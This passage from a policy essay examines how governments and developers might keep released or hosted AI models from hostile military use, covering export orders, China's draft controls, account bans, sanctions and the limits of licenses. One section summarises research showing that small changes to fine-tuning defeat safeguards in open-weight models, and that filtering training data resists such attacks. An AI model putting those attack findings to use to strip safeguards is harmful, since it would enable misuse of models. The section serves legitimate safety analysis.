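In late June, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to organizations on an approved list and to their foreign employees but kept the controls for everyone else, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He then lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security risks, according to DW. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

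This was much faster than any of the lawsuits over licenses, and Anthropic's copyright was irrelevant. It worked because Anthropic hosted the models and had not published their weights.

The order's legality is less clear. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes it as an unprecedented application of export law to the mere use of a model. A user who queries a hosted model receives an answer, while the model stays on the server. BIS had long held that letting a foreign customer run software remotely does not export it. Anthropic obeyed and negotiated, and no court appears to have ruled on the question.

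### China's draft

China proposed its own export controls on October 16, 2026, when its commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and science ministry published a draft as Announcement No. 48. They took comments until November 15. The draft would add 40 technologies to the catalogue of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. Of the 40, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. As of early December, the ministries do not appear to have issued the final list.

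According to the magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣智慧, 2026), China would restrict a large model's core technology if the model meets any one of three tests: at least 10^26 training operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten by capability. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. A separate ban would cover models trained on what China classes as core data, as AFP's *China Eyes Curbs On AI, Biotech, Solar Exports* (2026) also reports.

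The controls would not apply to technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. 荣智慧 therefore expects them to have little effect on the released versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max or on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so the exemption would not cover it.

A new release is not yet public, so it would need permission if it contained restricted technology. The commerce ministry's spokesperson promised automatic licensing for open-source exports, which would in most cases let companies export as soon as they filed. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also describes simplified licensing. For now, companies must register before transferring ownership of a listed technology abroad or licensing it for use there. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by October 22,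 according to a state-affiliated account cited in *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

Beijing's last chance to block access to a model's weights is before their open release, because an official who granted the automatic license would have no further say over who downloaded the weights or for what purpose. Beijing may become less willing to share China's best models. AsiaOne cites a July Reuters report that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting overseas access to the most advanced ones.

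China and the United States have treated hosted models quite differently.

| Measure | Sending unreleased weights abroad | Foreign use of a hosted model | Weights already published |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | License required above the threshold | Not covered | Exempt |
| US letter to Anthropic, June 2026 (lifted) | License required | License required | None involved |
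| Chinese draft, October 2026 | License or ban for listed technology | Exempt | Exempt |

The Chinese exemption for hosted use covers websites, apps and APIs. A company would need a license to install a restricted model on servers abroad, though it might qualify for an automatic one if it used its own overseas cloud.

None of these measures would stop the targeting firm from using the American developer's released weights. The Chinese draft also leaves the firm free to use released Chinese models. If both governments began to block the release of new weights, the firm would have to use older ones.

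### Closing the account

A company that hosts its model can exclude customers without a government order. Anthropic already barred users in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies controlled by owners there, wherever they operate (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*). The ban covers any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region. A Singapore laboratory 60 percent owned by a Beijing company would lose access even if it worked on crop diseases. Anthropic argued that laws in these regions can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. An excluded customer could sue in its home country to get its account back, as Tsargrad did against Google, but such a suit mainly threatens companies with assets in that country.

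Evasion is common. Resellers open accounts in permitted countries and resell access, so the company may not know who is using its models. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, partly through such resellers. It said they were training their own models on Claude's answers.

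Closing those accounts could stop new answers but could not retrieve the ones already given. An excluded user of a hosted model has to keep avoiding detection, whereas the targeting firm needs to download released weights only once.

### What remains within reach after release

Once the weights are public, anyone trying to stop the firm has to restrict its access to other things it needs, such as computers, money and staff.

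Hosting sites are easy to find, and those based in the US must obey its sanctions, but public files tend to stay available. In 2019 GitHub restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea to comply with sanctions, but users there kept access to public repositories. GitHub later obtained a US license to restore full service in Iran. Even if a site blocked the firm's country, copies on mirrors and torrents would remain available.

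Computing power is a better target if the model is large, because a firm that wants to run one the size of Kimi K3 may have to rent the hardware. In May 2025, BIS warned cloud companies that they may need a license if they know a customer will use advanced chips to train a model for military intelligence in China and certain other countries. A German data center that relies on American chips has reason to take this warning seriously. But it would have done little to restrict a model as small as ChatBIT, which could run on a single well-equipped machine.

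American staff are another weak point for the firm. BIS rules forbid Americans to support military intelligence in countries including China, Russia and Belarus without a license, even if the software is not export-controlled. An American engineer who fine-tuned public weights for a Russian military intelligence agency could therefore commit a crime, even though the download itself was unrestricted. The rule would not clearly cover the same work for an ordinary artillery brigade.

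A firm's subsidiaries and foreign bank accounts matter to governments and to a developer trying to collect a judgment. If the firm has a sales office in Poland, the developer could ask a Polish court to enforce an American judgment against the firm's assets there, subject to Polish law. A firm that sells only to its own army may have no assets abroad.

Sanctions on named users can reach further. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) records that the US Treasury listed Chinese companies on October 19, 2026, under that act, a law against trade secret theft. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that there were five companies, all linked to a former Google engineer accused of intellectual property theft. One is a Beijing venture fund. The terms for it, reproduced in Mr. Sanctions'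 *October 19, 2026* (2026), freeze its property under American jurisdiction and prohibit almost all transactions with it, except imports of goods.

That law would not help a developer that had published its weights, because they are no longer secret. The government could instead sanction the targeting firm for supplying a hostile army, whether or not the firm had violated anyone's rights. Since December 2023, the United States has also threatened to sanction foreign banks that handle significant transactions for Russia's military industry. A bank in Istanbul may then drop the firm even though Turkish law allows the business. A sanctioned firm can still run the model, but buying servers and getting paid for exports will be harder.

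The sanctioned company's government can also respond. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry condemned the October sanctions and promised "all necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies. The ministry also objected to an American order for federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI.

### Safeguards inside the weights

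Developers would not need these measures if the weights themselves resisted misuse. Henderson and Lemley cite work on models that are hard to adapt for harmful purposes, but Henderson and co-authors concede in one of those papers that an attacker with unlimited resources and full access can always break the safeguards. Qi, Wei, Henderson and colleagues showed in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that small changes to the fine-tuning procedure could defeat two prominent defenses.

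Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out texts related to biological threats before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such texts, and the filtering caused little loss of other abilities. They could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt.

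This method suits biological weapons because few ordinary users need the missing knowledge. Targeting software is different because a model that can count trucks in a satellite photograph of a warehouse can also count them at a barracks, and a developer can't remove one ability and keep the other. Henderson and Lemley make the same point about fraudulent emails, which can be identical to harmless ones.

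### Should a statute draw the line?

Henderson and Lemley favor legislation over developers' terms partly because those terms are hard to enforce, but also because enforcing them could let developers deter good-faith research, hold back competitors and acquire something like a copyright in material that the law leaves free. A statute must pass a legislature and applies to every model, including those released under the MIT license. They accept that without enforceable terms, developers would have fewer tools against misuse.

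In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration considered a mixed approach in which officials could review and approve a model's license before the developer released the weights. Official approval would not make the license's restrictions any easier to enforce in Belarus.

Export controls rest on statutes, but they don't necessarily draw the line that Henderson and Lemley have in mind. The June order sorted users by nationality, so it excluded a hospital in Lyon as well as Russian military intelligence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that officials addressed the order to one company and did not publish it. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, later told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed it and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Lawfare's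 *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats the order and related government actions as a de facto licensing system. A developer's license, by contrast, is public, and a user who dislikes it can choose another model.

Some statutes do prohibit uses that involve the worst weapons. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to prohibit private groups from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A terrorist group that used released weights to design a biological weapon would therefore be committing a crime in nearly any country, whether or not that country recognized American copyrights. States have implemented the resolution unevenly, but a developer's license adds little where mass murder is already a crime.

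No comparable rule exists for ordinary military use, and none is likely, because states regard arming themselves as lawful and the targeting firm's customer is its own government. Henderson and Lemley's preferred solution works when a legislature wants to stop the conduct and has authority over the people responsible, as California did with the websites that made sexual images. The US Congress could forbid Americans to help the firm, but it could not make police in the firm's country act against it.

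A developer determined to keep its model away from that army would have to keep the weights private and screen its customers. Hospitals could then no longer run the model on their own machines, and outside researchers could no longer examine its weights. Whether this is worthwhile depends largely on what else the army can download. If an unrestricted model of similar quality is already public, withholding the weights mostly hurts civilian users.
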